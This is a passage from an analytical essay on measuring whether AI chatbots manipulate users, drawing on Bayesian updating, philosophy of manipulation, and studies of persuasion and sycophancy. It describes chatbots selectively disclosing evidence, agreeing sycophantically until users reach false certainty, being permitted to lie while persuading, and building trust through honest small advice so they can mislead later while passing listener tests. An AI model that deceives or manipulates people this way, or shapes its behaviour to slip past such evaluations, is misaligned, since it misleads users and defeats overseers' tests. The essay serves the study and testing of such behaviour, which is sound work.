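Suppose the borrower thinks there is a probability *r* that the chatbot recommends whichever loan is cheaper, and that otherwise it recommends D regardless. The chatbot will then certainly recommend D if D is cheaper, and will recommend it with probability 1 − *r* if C is cheaper. A recommendation of D is therefore 1/(1 − *r*) times as likely if D is cheaper as if C is. When *r* is 0.9, this ratio is 10, and the borrower's belief that C is cheaper should fall from 80 to about 29 per cent. When *r* is 0.5, the ratio is 2, and the belief should fall to 67 per cent. When *r* is zero, the ratio is 1, and the belief should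 stay at 80 per cent.

If an AI would assert a claim just as often and as confidently whether or not it was true, its assertions are no evidence for the claim. The borrower should therefore be moved only by content they can check, such as the forecast or the terms of the contract. They should also allow for the chatbot having picked the most favourable forecast. The theory behind *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) implies that selective disclosure can steer even a listener who follows Bayes' rule.

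The calculation also bears on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, in which the chatbot had half the effect on people who saw its secret instructions. Once people knew that someone had told the chatbot which side to take, its recommendation was no evidence for that side, but they had no reason to doubt any fact they could check for themselves.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford applied Bayes' rule to everyday argument in a series of papers from the 2000s. They treat an argument's strength as a matter of degree that depends on its content, and they use this to explain why some arguments that textbooks list as fallacies can be reasonable. For example, someone might argue that a loan has no early repayment charge because the contract doesn't mention one. Logic textbooks call this an argument from ignorance. It is strong if lenders must list every charge in the contract, because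 they would then rarely omit one, and weak if they can list charges in a separate document. This approach also answers O'Keefe's complaint that psychologists had defined strong arguments as those that persuade, because a likelihood ratio measures strength without reference to whether anyone was convinced.

In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), Karabelnicoff and Madsen tested a Bayesian model that combines the quality of an argument with the reliability of its source. They analysed answers from 232 professionals who read emails in which one employee of a fictional marketing agency advised another. They varied how helpful and knowledgeable the adviser was, and whether the advice rested on data or on opinion. Half the participants saw the sign-off "(Edited by ChatGPT)", though people had written all the emails. Before and after each exchange, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the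 recipient was to follow the advice.

Ratings rose about 21 points more for a reliable adviser than for an unreliable one, and about 19 points more for a strong argument than for a weak one. The ChatGPT label lowered ratings by about 7 points but didn't detectably change how much weight people gave to the adviser or the argument. The model's predictions accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in people's final ratings.

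That figure is weaker evidence of rational updating than it looks. It shows that ratings were higher where the model predicted higher ones, but not that people changed their estimates by the right amount. If everyone had updated half as much as they should, the predictions and ratings could still have lined up closely. The participants were also predicting someone else's decision, not changing their own minds. As a useful precaution, the researchers took the model's inputs from a separate group of 70 people who had rated the emails beforehand. They also dropped eight participants who started at 0 or 100 per cent, since under Bayes' rule no evidence can change the belief of someone who is already certain.

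### How people update when nobody manipulates them

People depart from Bayes' rule even when judging which urn some coloured chips came from. Ward Edwards, the psychologist who pioneered this research in the 1960s, gave an example with two urns, one containing 70 per cent red chips and the other 70 per cent blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, of which eight are red. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70 or 80 per cent, but the right answer is 97 per cent. Their updating ratio is between 0.25 and 0.4. Psychologists call this underreaction conservatism.

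Conservatism gets worse as evidence accumulates. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a similar problem with two decks of cards. Two thirds of deck A's cards carried one mark, and two thirds of deck B's carried another. After a draw of four A-type cards and two B-type cards, the typical participant was 68 per cent sure that the cards came from deck A, when the correct answer was 80 per cent. After a draw of 40 and 20, the typical answer was 70 per cent and the correct answer was 99.9999 per cent. The updating ratio fell from 0.54 to 0.06 because people attended to the proportion of each type and almost ignored the number of cards drawn.

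Pooled results from 16 papers give an average ratio of about 0.2, or 0.4 in experiments that paid people for accurate answers. After a single draw, the ratio is about 0.7. A tester who flags only ratios above 1 will therefore miss a good deal of manipulation. If people who read a set of facts on a plain sheet move 0.3 of the warranted distance, and people who hear the same facts from a chatbot move 0.9, the chatbot has tripled the response while staying below the benchmark. A chatbot that presents a lot of evidence will also tend to score lower than one that offers a single fact, however it presents that evidence.

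Another common error pushes the ratio the opposite way in many persuasion experiments. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to what one believed before the evidence arrived. The economist David Grether proposed a model in 1980 that covers both errors, and *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) sets it out in odds form:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^α × (prior odds)^β

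α is the weight a person puts on the new evidence, and β is the weight they put on their starting belief. When both are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. An α below 1 means underreaction to the evidence, and a β below 1 means base-rate neglect. Taking logarithms makes the formula linear, so researchers can estimate both weights from people's answers with an ordinary regression.

The table applies the model to the borrower who was 80 per cent sure that loan C was cheaper and judged the forecast four times as likely if loan D were cheaper.

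| Weight on evidence (α) | Weight on starting belief (β) | Final belief in C | Updating ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |

A borrower who forgets their starting belief has an updating ratio of 2 even without manipulation. A borrower who gives both their starting belief and the evidence half the proper weight still reaches exactly the warranted belief, because the two errors cancel.

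Base-rate neglect raises the updating ratio when the evidence opposes the starting belief and lowers it when the evidence supports that belief. If the forecast had favoured C, the borrower should have risen from 80 to 94 per cent. With half weight on the starting belief they would have reached only 89, for an updating ratio of 0.5, compared with 1.5 when the forecast opposed C. In many persuasion experiments the AI argues against what people already think, so base-rate neglect makes its influence look excessive. Testers can avoid this by recruiting people who are close to 50 per cent, because at even odds the weight on the starting belief makes no difference.

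Some people also overreact to evidence. Studies in this tradition typically find base-rate neglect, and find underreaction more often than overreaction, but in the data behind *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), overreaction was the most common pattern among individuals. A few participants changed their beliefs in the opposite direction from the evidence. Some people who talk to an honest chatbot will therefore have ratios above 1, and testers need to know how often this happens before they interpret such ratios.

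Grether's regression can provide that comparison. Testers would give one group the evidence on a plain sheet and another group the same evidence through the chatbot, then estimate the weights for each group. They would also include a constant to capture any push towards the chatbot's position that doesn't depend on the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups put a weight of 0.5 on the evidence, but the chatbot group has a constant of 0.7 in log odds while the other group has none. The chatbot has then roughly doubled the odds in favour of its position, however strong the evidence was. Someone who started at 50 per cent and saw evidence that pointed neither way would move to about 67 per cent. That push is not reason-responsive, at least by the borrowers' own judgments of the evidence.

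### Recent attempts

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how people revise their opinion of an AI's accuracy. Their 240 American participants checked grammar, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures, with ten questions of each type. They could answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI. They then saw the correct answer alongside the AI's, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next one right. The AI was a script that was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures.

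To calculate how far each person should move, the researchers needed to know how firmly that person held their starting opinion. Before each task, they asked what the person would believe if the AI's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. Suppose someone starts at 60 and expects to move to 64 after a right answer and 54 after a wrong one. These expectations fit an opinion based on the equivalent of nine earlier observations, so a tenth observation moves it a tenth of the way to 100 or 0. The researchers could then calculate the Bayesian step after every later answer, which shrinks as the person sees more answers.

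Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence warranted (an estimated ratio of 0.52). Other rules for deciding which data to keep gave 0.47 to 0.49. The strictest rule left 3,430 of the 7,200 trials, because many people's answers to the "what if" questions failed basic checks, such as whether they expected to trust the AI more after a right answer than after a wrong one. Random errors in those answers would tend to pull the estimate towards zero, so part of the shortfall may be measurement error.

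Nobody was trying to persuade these participants, so the result is a baseline, not evidence about manipulation. But a bypass test could also ask people, as this study did, how much a piece of evidence would move them before they see it, when the AI's way of presenting it can't affect their answer.

The participants also carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. If one person rated the AI 10 points higher than another did at the end of a task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. The researchers regard this as an error because the tasks are unrelated, but expecting a single system's abilities to be connected isn't obviously irrational. The carryover matters for a bypass test because the calculation of source reliability depends on people's opinion of the source. Someone whose chatbot has been good at correcting their emails may trust what it says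 about loans before it has shown any reliability on that subject.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's beliefs during persuasion. It analysed 255 conversations between people in the United States and GPT-5. In nearly all of them, the model argued against the side the person leaned towards. The researchers had told the model that it could lie. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", at the start, after each of the AI's messages and at the end. Of the 84 people who discussed that statement, about half barely changed their ratings. Most of the others shifted sharply in the early messages, then moved gradually part of the way back.

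Measuring beliefs only at the start and end would have missed the early jump. With ratings after every message, testers could calculate an updating ratio for each message and see whether the jump followed a forecast or a compliment. Moore and colleagues didn't calculate these ratios because they never asked participants how strong they thought the evidence was. They report that people moved less in conversations where the AI spent more effort building up its own credibility, as one would hope if an AI's praise of itself has no value as evidence. This is only a correlation across 32 conversations, although the researchers found the same pattern in an older set of 750 debates.

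Moore and colleagues simulated a human participant with a Bayesian network, a set of linked claims whose probabilities affect one another. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims, and a formula converts each claim into a likelihood ratio. For example, a claim that scores 0.9 on a scale from 0 (against the persuader's position) to 1 (for it) and has a force of 0.5 gets a likelihood ratio of 1 + 0.5 × 2 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 1.4, which would raise a belief from 50 to 58 per cent. But the force depends partly on whether the rhetoric suits the simulated person, so one designed to be emotional responds more to emotional appeals. The network therefore models how people change their beliefs, including in response to appeals that contain no evidence, and can't serve as a benchmark for how much they should change them.

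The study also shows the danger of testing a chatbot on simulated people. The researchers tried a persuader that only repeated, in every message, that the statement was true (or false, when arguing against it). Compared with GPT-5's arguments, this persuader moved two simulators, made by instructing ordinary language models to play a participant, about 8 and 10 points further, but moved the network 7 points less. A tester who used the ordinary simulators would have ranked repetition among the most persuasive strategies. No human participants faced the repetitive persuader, so we don't know which simulator came closer to real people on this point. The network was at most slightly better than the others at predicting real participants' final beliefs.

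In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) also simulated the people being persuaded. They took transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had a language model label the strength of each piece of evidence and how much it overlapped with the others. Human volunteers only checked the labels. Other language models then played the court, with instructions to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, conservatively, or by Grether's formula. Large models followed the instructions fairly well, but small ones needed further training to do so. This is useful for building simulated audiences with known biases, but it does not show how jurors or chatbot users behave.

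They presented the same evidence in two orders, with the items most favourable to the prosecution either first or last, and this part of their design would transfer well to people. Under Bayes' rule, the order makes no difference to the final belief. Testers could have a chatbot present the same facts in two orders and compare people's final beliefs, without asking anyone for a likelihood ratio. Order affects people's beliefs in ordinary experiments, so the testers would again need to compare the chatbot with a plain sheet of facts.

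### Where the benchmark goes wrong

The likelihood ratio is the least reliable part of the calculation, because the chatbot may also have influenced how the borrower judges the evidence. Suppose its confident manner convinces the borrower that such forecasts are hardly ever wrong, and that this one is 16 times as likely if D is cheaper than if it isn't. The warranted belief that D is cheaper becomes 20 per cent. If the borrower ends at 20 per cent, the updating ratio is 1 and the chatbot passes the test, although its manner caused most of the change in belief. A lie that the borrower believes produces the same result.

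Testers can ask the borrower for the likelihood ratio before the conversation, as Biswas and colleagues did, or ask other people who see the evidence on a plain sheet. But a chatbot often produces evidence that nobody could have described in advance, and other people's judgments may be wrong for this borrower, who might know that the forecaster has a poor record. Many people also confuse the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with the probability of the claim given the evidence, and a borrower who can't judge forecasts at all can only guess.

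Overlapping evidence causes a different problem. Suppose the chatbot shows the borrower a further forecast that also favours D. If the forecasters worked independently, the likelihood ratios multiply to 1/16 and the borrower's belief in C should fall to 20 per cent. If one forecaster copied the other, the copy adds no evidence and the belief should stay at 50 per cent. A borrower who counts the same evidence twice ends up at 20 per cent when 50 is warranted, which gives an updating ratio of 2.

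Professionals make this mistake as well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. They treated their own reading and the AI's prediction as independent, although both came partly from the same image. They also gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own. The researchers had a reference diagnosis for every patient, drawn from five specialists, so they could estimate from the cases what each combination of human and AI opinion warranted, without asking the radiologists to judge likelihood ratios. This removes the risk of contaminated judgments, but it works only where testers have many similar cases with known answers,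 as they might for medical images or loan costs but would not for most political questions.

A persuader could exploit double counting deliberately. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a 2022 proof by Levy and colleagues that a sender can use many suitably related signals to lead a listener who ignores their overlap to almost any belief. A chatbot could do something similar by citing ten articles that all rely on one press release. The benchmark would miss this if the testers also double counted. If they asked how strong each article was and multiplied the answers, they would compute an extreme warranted belief and conclude that the borrower had moved no further than the evidence justified. They need to ask about the whole set of evidence at once, or trace each item to its origin.

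Many of the questions on which people worry about AI influence have no warranted answer. Moore and colleagues' experiment used mostly matters of opinion, and they acknowledge that there is no correct belief to compare people with. They also asked how much participants agreed with each statement, and agreeing at 80 out of 100 is not the same as thinking the statement 80 per cent likely to be true. The same difficulty applies to personal decisions. Whether loan D will cost less is a question of fact, but whether it is the better loan for this borrower also depends on how much they mind unpredictable payments. Testers can apply Bayes' rule to the factual part, but if the chatbot's main effect was to persuade the borrower to stop caring about predictability, the updating ratio would not measure it.

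## Manipulating people with good reasons

The chatbot that compared two loans by their monthly payments and left out the fee said nothing false, and the borrower's reasoning worked properly. A defender of the bypass view can reply that withholding the fee corrupted that reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, goes further and argues that someone can manipulate others using only good reasons or sound arguments. If he is right, the tests described so far would all miss such cases, because they examine the person being influenced.

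### Gorin's counterexamples

Gorin considers the claim that manipulators always bypass or subvert people's reasoning. He gives a counterexample, revises the claim to avoid it, and then gives a counterexample to the revised claim. To show that manipulators don't always bypass reasoning, he describes a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The voters infer that he shares their outlook and vote for him. The politician's plan depends on that inference, so he has not bypassed their reasoning.

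Perhaps the manipulator subverted rational agency instead of bypassing it. That could mean putting people into a state in which they can't think properly, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. But in one of Gorin's examples, a doctor manipulates a 90-year-old patient without creating such a state. He wants her to stop demanding a treatment he considers futile, so he tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she turns it down. He only exploits a bias she already has.

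Subverting could also mean stopping reasoning from serving its function of helping people pursue their own ends. The doctor did that, since his patient wanted every chance of a longer life. But in another case, Jacques believes that life would be meaningless, and not worth continuing, if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, brings him the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James did not interfere with Jacques's reasoning, and the conclusion followed from Jacques's beliefs.

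A defender may answer that reasoning should lead people to what they really have reason to do, and that James exploited a mistaken belief about what makes life worth living. The philosopher Claudia Mills holds a similar view, on which manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. She also observes that they judge reasons by whether they work. Gorin points out that a good reason may work best, and he offers two cases in which it does:

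- Someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months' time. To earn the friend's trust, they spend those months giving sensible advice, sound arguments and easily checked facts. Then they have to leave the country and never tell the lie.
- A presidential candidate cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which most voters don't want. She adopts whatever other policies the polls favour, argues well for them and wins. Gorin stipulates that these policies really are the right ones.

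The friend had good reason to trust the advice, and the voters had good reason to back the policies. Gorin thinks both were manipulated anyway, and that the friend would be right to say so after finding the plotter's diary. His argument depends on readers sharing that judgment.

Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which places the fault in how the speaker chooses what to say. Suppose a chatbot's operator wants to sell loan A, and the chatbot gives the true total costs because they happen to favour A. If loan B's fee had been €40 instead of €400, the chatbot would have left out the costs and praised A's customer service. The borrower's belief tracks the reasons, but the chatbot would have promoted A whether or not the reasons favoured it.

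### Negligence and withheld truths

The philosopher Michael Klenk bases his definition of manipulation on this in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. For Klenk, a method of influence reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what the reasons support because they recognise those reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this as well as arguments. A persuader chooses a method because it reveals reasons, and would have chosen another if it hadn't. Klenk also requires that the persuader's method would in fact reveal reasons. A manipulator is negligent about this and uses whatever works. Klenk's example of a manipulator is a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment only because voters care about it.

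Klenk's standard concerns only the means of influence. A marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits can meet it without caring about the lives of the people who read it. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) applies the idea to digital systems under the name of careless influence. Because the account requires only negligence, it is easier to apply to an AI than one based on intention. A tester can examine how the system selects what it tells people without settling whether it intends anything.

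Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a speaker, Anna, who cares a good deal about the truth. She is discussing abortion with Bob and sincerely believes that her pro-choice position is correct. She deliberately doesn't mention some accurate facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would wrongly take them as evidence against her position. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. It requires that Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something she believes and considers justified, that she suppresses a truth for fear it will mislead him, and that he has no compelling reason to expect her to suppress it.

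That last condition excuses barristers and salespeople, whose listeners know they are hearing one side. Lack of time can excuse a short message but not a long conversation, so it seldom excuses a chatbot that has exchanged twenty messages with someone. Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it would stop working once the listener understood it. Anna's silence fails this test. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr in effect ran it when they showed people their chatbot's secret instructions.

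### Replies on behalf of the bypass view

A defender can point out that the plotter and the candidate both hid their purpose, which their listeners would have wanted to weigh. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad thinks manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. On this view, manipulators do bypass people's reasoning, because people who don't know the real purpose never consider whether to resist it. Gorin replies that the friend had no reason to withhold trust, because the lie never came. But a plan to deceive someone seems to give them a reason to be careful as soon as it exists, even if an accident later prevents the deception. Nagging is a stronger objection, because its purpose is usually obvious. Noggle raises it against this view as well in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

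Massimo Renzo's account, which Noggle also describes, drops the bypassing requirement but keeps the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason. On his account, manipulators use people's own reasoning to make them respond poorly to their reasons, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for a wrong reason. This covers the doctor's patient but has more trouble with Gorin's candidate, whose supporters voted for the right policies because those policies were right.

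Defenders can also deny that the two cases are manipulation. They might say the plotter and the candidate are insincere, which is a separate fault. This saves the definition but doesn't help a developer, who presumably wants to know whether a chatbot would have argued just as well for something false, even if that isn't manipulation.

### Steering someone who reasons correctly

Suppose ten independent studies have tested whether loans like D are cheaper than loans like C. Five favour D and five favour C. Each study is twice as likely to favour a loan if that loan really is cheaper than if it isn't, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2. A borrower who starts at 50 per cent and sees all ten should stay there, because the two sides cancel. If a chatbot shows only the five that favour D, a borrower who takes these for the whole record should double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, and become 97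 per cent sure that D is cheaper.

This chatbot would count as non-manipulative under every listener test. The borrower's belief shifts exactly as much as the displayed evidence warrants, so the updating ratio is 1. Weaker studies would have shifted it less, and without any studies the chatbot would have had no effect. A plain sheet listing the same five studies would have worked just as well.

A borrower who knew how the chatbot chose the studies would discount them. The table is based on the assumption that the chatbot shows five favourable studies whenever it can find that many.

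| What the borrower knows | Likelihood ratio for D | Warranted belief that D is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the selection | 32 | 97% |
| The chatbot picked five from ten | 4.3 | 81% |
| The chatbot picked five from twenty | 1.2 | 54% |
| The results of all ten studies | 1 | 50% |

With a likelihood ratio of 2, a study gives the right answer two times in three. The chance that at least five of ten studies favour D is 92 per cent if D is cheaper and 21 per cent if C is cheaper, hence the ratio of 4.3. With twenty studies, the chatbot could almost always find five in favour of D even if C were cheaper, so finding them is very weak evidence that D is cheaper. A chatbot that can search thousands of articles is closer to the twenty-study case, and its users can't see how many articles it passed over.

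Knowing about the selection doesn't always protect people. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

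The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it incriminates 30 of each. The judge correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60. She would have convicted nobody without an investigation, and only the 30 guilty with a perfect one.

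The judge puts the chance of guilt at 50 per cent for 60 of every 100 defendants and at zero for the other 40, so her average belief stays at the 30 per cent she started with. A persuasion experiment that measured only average belief change would show no effect, although convictions rose from none to 60 per cent. The judge also gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as she would have by acquitting everyone. The prosecutor's method passes Breakey's sunlight test because it works when done openly.

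The method depends on a threshold, since the prosecutor gains by bringing as many defendants as possible just up to the point where the judge acts. It also depends on the judge being able to rely on the description of the investigation. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to apply the method to conversation by having language models say how honest they were likely to be. In one of their examples, a car seller tells a buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, the seller lies about it 80 per cent of the time. The buyer can then calculate how much weight to give the seller's praise.

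In tests where other language models played the listener, GPT-5 succeeded 98 per cent of the time when it spelled out this calculation, compared with 63 per cent with a simple persuasive prompt. Some small models gained almost nothing from the method. Unlike the judge, the buyer has only the seller's word for the 20 per cent. If that figure is false, the seller has misled the buyer with a lie that nobody can easily check.

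### Agreeable chatbots

A chatbot can select evidence in a misleading way without favouring any conclusion, if it agrees with whoever is talking. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between such a chatbot and a user who follows Bayes' rule. The user starts at 50 per cent on a claim that is true. In each of 100 rounds, the user expresses an opinion and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points the right way 60 per cent of the time. The chatbot then either reports one at random or says whatever best supports the user's latest opinion. The researchers varied how often it did the latter, ran 10,000 conversations at each setting, and counted how often users became at least 99 per cent sure that the claim was false.

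When the chatbot could invent evidence and always agreed, half the users came to believe something false, because each user's first opinion decided what they ended up believing. When it could report only true facts, fewer users went wrong, but even a chatbot that agreed in one round out of ten misled significantly more of them than a neutral chatbot did. When a user voiced an early doubt, the chatbot picked a fact that supported it, which made the user more likely to voice the doubt again.

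These users wrongly assumed that the chatbot was neutral. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew it might be agreeable and estimated how agreeable it was from its replies. These informed users did much better, but some still became sure of the falsehood. The chatbot limited to true facts misled them more than the one that could invent facts, probably because selected truths leave fewer signs of bias. The researchers compare this with the prosecutor's success against a fully informed judge.

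The result for informed users is easy to overstate. Someone who reasons correctly and is 99 per cent sure should be wrong only about once in a hundred times. Averaged over all the levels of agreeableness these users consider possible, no more than about one conversation in a hundred can end with the user 99 per cent sure of something false. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be a lot of people. Real people usually underreact to evidence, so they may also drift more slowly than simulated users, whether towards the truth or away from it.

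Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar mechanism on people. They first proved that if a chatbot gives each user examples typical of their own guess, each user becomes surer of that guess, but users on average get no closer to the truth. They then asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". An AI gave the participants more examples, and they revised their guesses.

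Among people who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points out of 100. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9 per cent found it and confidence rose by 5 points. Results were similar with a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses with sets that fitted the rule, as 8.4 per cent found it and confidence rose by 9.5 points. Its examples were genuine but unrepresentative. A five-minute number puzzle can't show how strong the effect is on beliefs people care about.

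### Testing the speaker

Listener tests don't flag this kind of influence, so testers also need to examine how an AI chooses what to tell people. Klenk suggests that causal models could identify manipulation by showing which method an influencer would have chosen in other circumstances. That is hard to establish for a human, who can't have the same conversation twice, but testers can rerun an AI from the same starting point hundreds of times with one fact changed.

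One test is whether the AI would still offer a reason, or replace it with an equally confident one, if the reason were bad. Testers could give a chatbot its usual operator instructions and a file of ten studies on loans C and D, and vary how many studies favour D. Suppose Wren, the invented chatbot whose listeners responded well to argument strength, recommends D in 95 runs out of 100 when eight studies favour D, and in 93 when only two do. Its recommendation hardly depends on the evidence, even though each listener may be sensibly weighing what they hear.

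Breakey's Anna would pass that test, since she would change her mind if the evidence changed. To catch an AI that behaves like her, testers would have to compare what it had in its file with what it showed. If the file has five studies on each side and the AI mentions only those favouring D, it is hiding the rest. A short answer can't include everything, so testers should also continue the conversation and ask whether anything counts against D. They also need to vary who is asking. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot will probably agree both with someone who thinks films are getting longer and with someone who thinks they are getting shorter. If it does, its agreement is not evidence for either view.

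Another test is whether the AI can argue the other side equally well when instructed to. The chatbots in the Polish election experiment were equally persuasive for either candidate. That is a reason to discount an AI's persuasiveness, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because a good barrister has the same skill. Whether the AI is manipulating people depends on whether it uses that skill on people who think they are getting impartial advice.

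These tests would miss a manipulator like Gorin's plotter. During the two months of preparation, the plotter would never offer a bad reason, because one discovered falsehood would ruin the plan. An AI that gave honest advice on small matters to mislead people on a large one would also pass, unless testers included questions on which it had something to gain.

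## Evidence from people's thoughts, memory and mediation analysis

The listener tests described so far use changes in people's ratings to infer how they reached a new belief. Researchers can also ask people what they were thinking or what they remember, and estimate how much of a message's effect passed through those thoughts.

### Listing thoughts

Researchers usually study people's thoughts about a message through thought-listing. Right after receiving the message, participants spend a few minutes writing down everything that went through their minds, one thought per box. Coders who don't know which message each person received mark every thought as favourable to the message's position, unfavourable or irrelevant. Researchers check whether the balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts correlates with belief change.

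The theory behind thought-listing comes from the psychologist Anthony Greenwald, who argued in 1968 that people largely persuade themselves, because they react to a message with thoughts of their own and remember those better than the message. Petty and Cacioppo later made thought-listing a standard way to measure elaboration. In *Self-Statements and Self-Evaluations* (1979), Cacioppo, Glass and Merluzzi credit the technique to Greenwald and to Timothy Brock, who had published a version in 1967. They asked men who were expecting to talk to an unfamiliar woman to list their thoughts, and the more socially anxious men wrote more negative things about themselves. The lists can therefore reflect a state of mind, in this case social anxiety, that researchers have measured separately.

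Suppose a borrower talks to the chatbot that honestly compared the total costs of loans A and B, then immediately writes down five thoughts. The usual coding gives only the middle column of this table.

| Thought | Direction | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| "€400 in fees is a lot" | Favourable to A | The loans |
| "So A is about €260 cheaper overall" | Favourable to A | The loans |
| "A's interest rate is still higher, though" | Unfavourable to A | The loans |
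| "It's being very patient with me" | Favourable to A | The chatbot |
| "I need to ring my sister" | Irrelevant | – |

Three favourable thoughts and one unfavourable one give a balance of (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. The borrower who heard about the midnight deadline might have written "I'd better be quick", "only a few left, so it must be good" and "it sounds very sure", for the maximum balance of 1. A researcher using that balance could correctly predict that both borrowers would move towards loan A, but couldn't tell which had weighed any reasons. To test for bypassing, coders also need the last column, which separates thoughts about the loans from thoughts about the chatbot or the deadline.

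Even with that column, the test misses corrupted reasoning. The borrower misled by the comparison of monthly payments might have written "€2 a month less" and "that's €120 over five years". Both thoughts are about the loans, and the arithmetic is right.

The order of the questions causes another problem. If people list their thoughts before rating the claim, the listing may make them think harder, which researchers call reactivity. If they rate the claim first, they may write down thoughts that justify the rating. The political scientist Diana Mutz, who used thought-listing in telephone surveys about candidates, asked for people's preferences first to prevent reactivity, but that order leaves the risk of rationalization. Testers can randomize the order for each participant and see whether it changes the answers, but if it does, they still won't know which answers are closer to the truth.

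Collecting thoughts during a conversation avoids some of this. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of ordinary chatbot use rather than persuasion, people chatted with an AI for ten minutes and wrote notes, hidden from the AI, on their reaction to each response and their reason for sending each message. Depending on the topic, between 69 and 76 per cent of the reactions were explicit approval. A tester could learn from these that users were satisfied, but not necessarily why. The researchers also told participants that the quality of their notes would be evaluated, so people probably paid more attention than they would at home.

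### What people remember

In the 1950s, many psychologists thought that a message persuaded people to the extent that they learned its content. If they were right, testers could ask borrowers afterwards what the chatbot had told them about the loans. Borrowers who remembered the fee and the total costs would have been persuaded by reasons, and those who remembered nothing by something else.

How well people remember a message is a poor predictor of how much it persuades them, mainly because people often revise their beliefs as they read. A borrower may raise their rating of loan A when they read about the fee and again when they see the totals. A week later they remember that A was cheaper, but not by how much or why. Their belief responded to reasons they can no longer state. The other borrower may remember the midnight deadline well, so a recall test could wrongly identify the honest chatbot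 as the manipulative one.

Recall matters more when people form their opinion after the message. In 1986 the psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park distinguished judgments people make as information arrives from judgments they later form from memory. Someone who chats idly about loans and only decides to borrow the following month has to rely on what they still remember, so a vivid detail may outweigh an important one. Most AI persuasion experiments ask for a rating immediately, so recall is more useful in them as a check on attention. If borrowers can't name a single fact a minute after the conversation, they may never have read the facts.

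### Misreporting one's own reasons

Asking people directly why they changed their minds, instead of studying their thoughts and memories, may give testers unreliable answers. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave the classic reasons for doubting such answers in a 1977 article called "Telling more than we can know". In one of their studies, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

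Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of a warm chatbot. Students watched an interview with a lecturer who had a foreign accent and who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the cold version found his accent and mannerisms irritating, while those who saw the warm version tended to find them appealing. His manner had affected how they judged his accent, but students who saw the cold version tended to think that things like his accent had made them dislike him. A borrower who likes a chatbot might similarly judge its arguments to be better than they are, and then sincerely report that the arguments were convincing.

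Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked what influenced them often give a plausible theory about what would influence someone. They noted that outsiders who only hear the situation described tend to give the same explanations. Testers could show a transcript to people who took no part in the conversation and ask what probably persuaded the user. If the outsiders' guesses match the user's account, that account may contain no special knowledge. It could still be right, since common-sense theories are sometimes correct.

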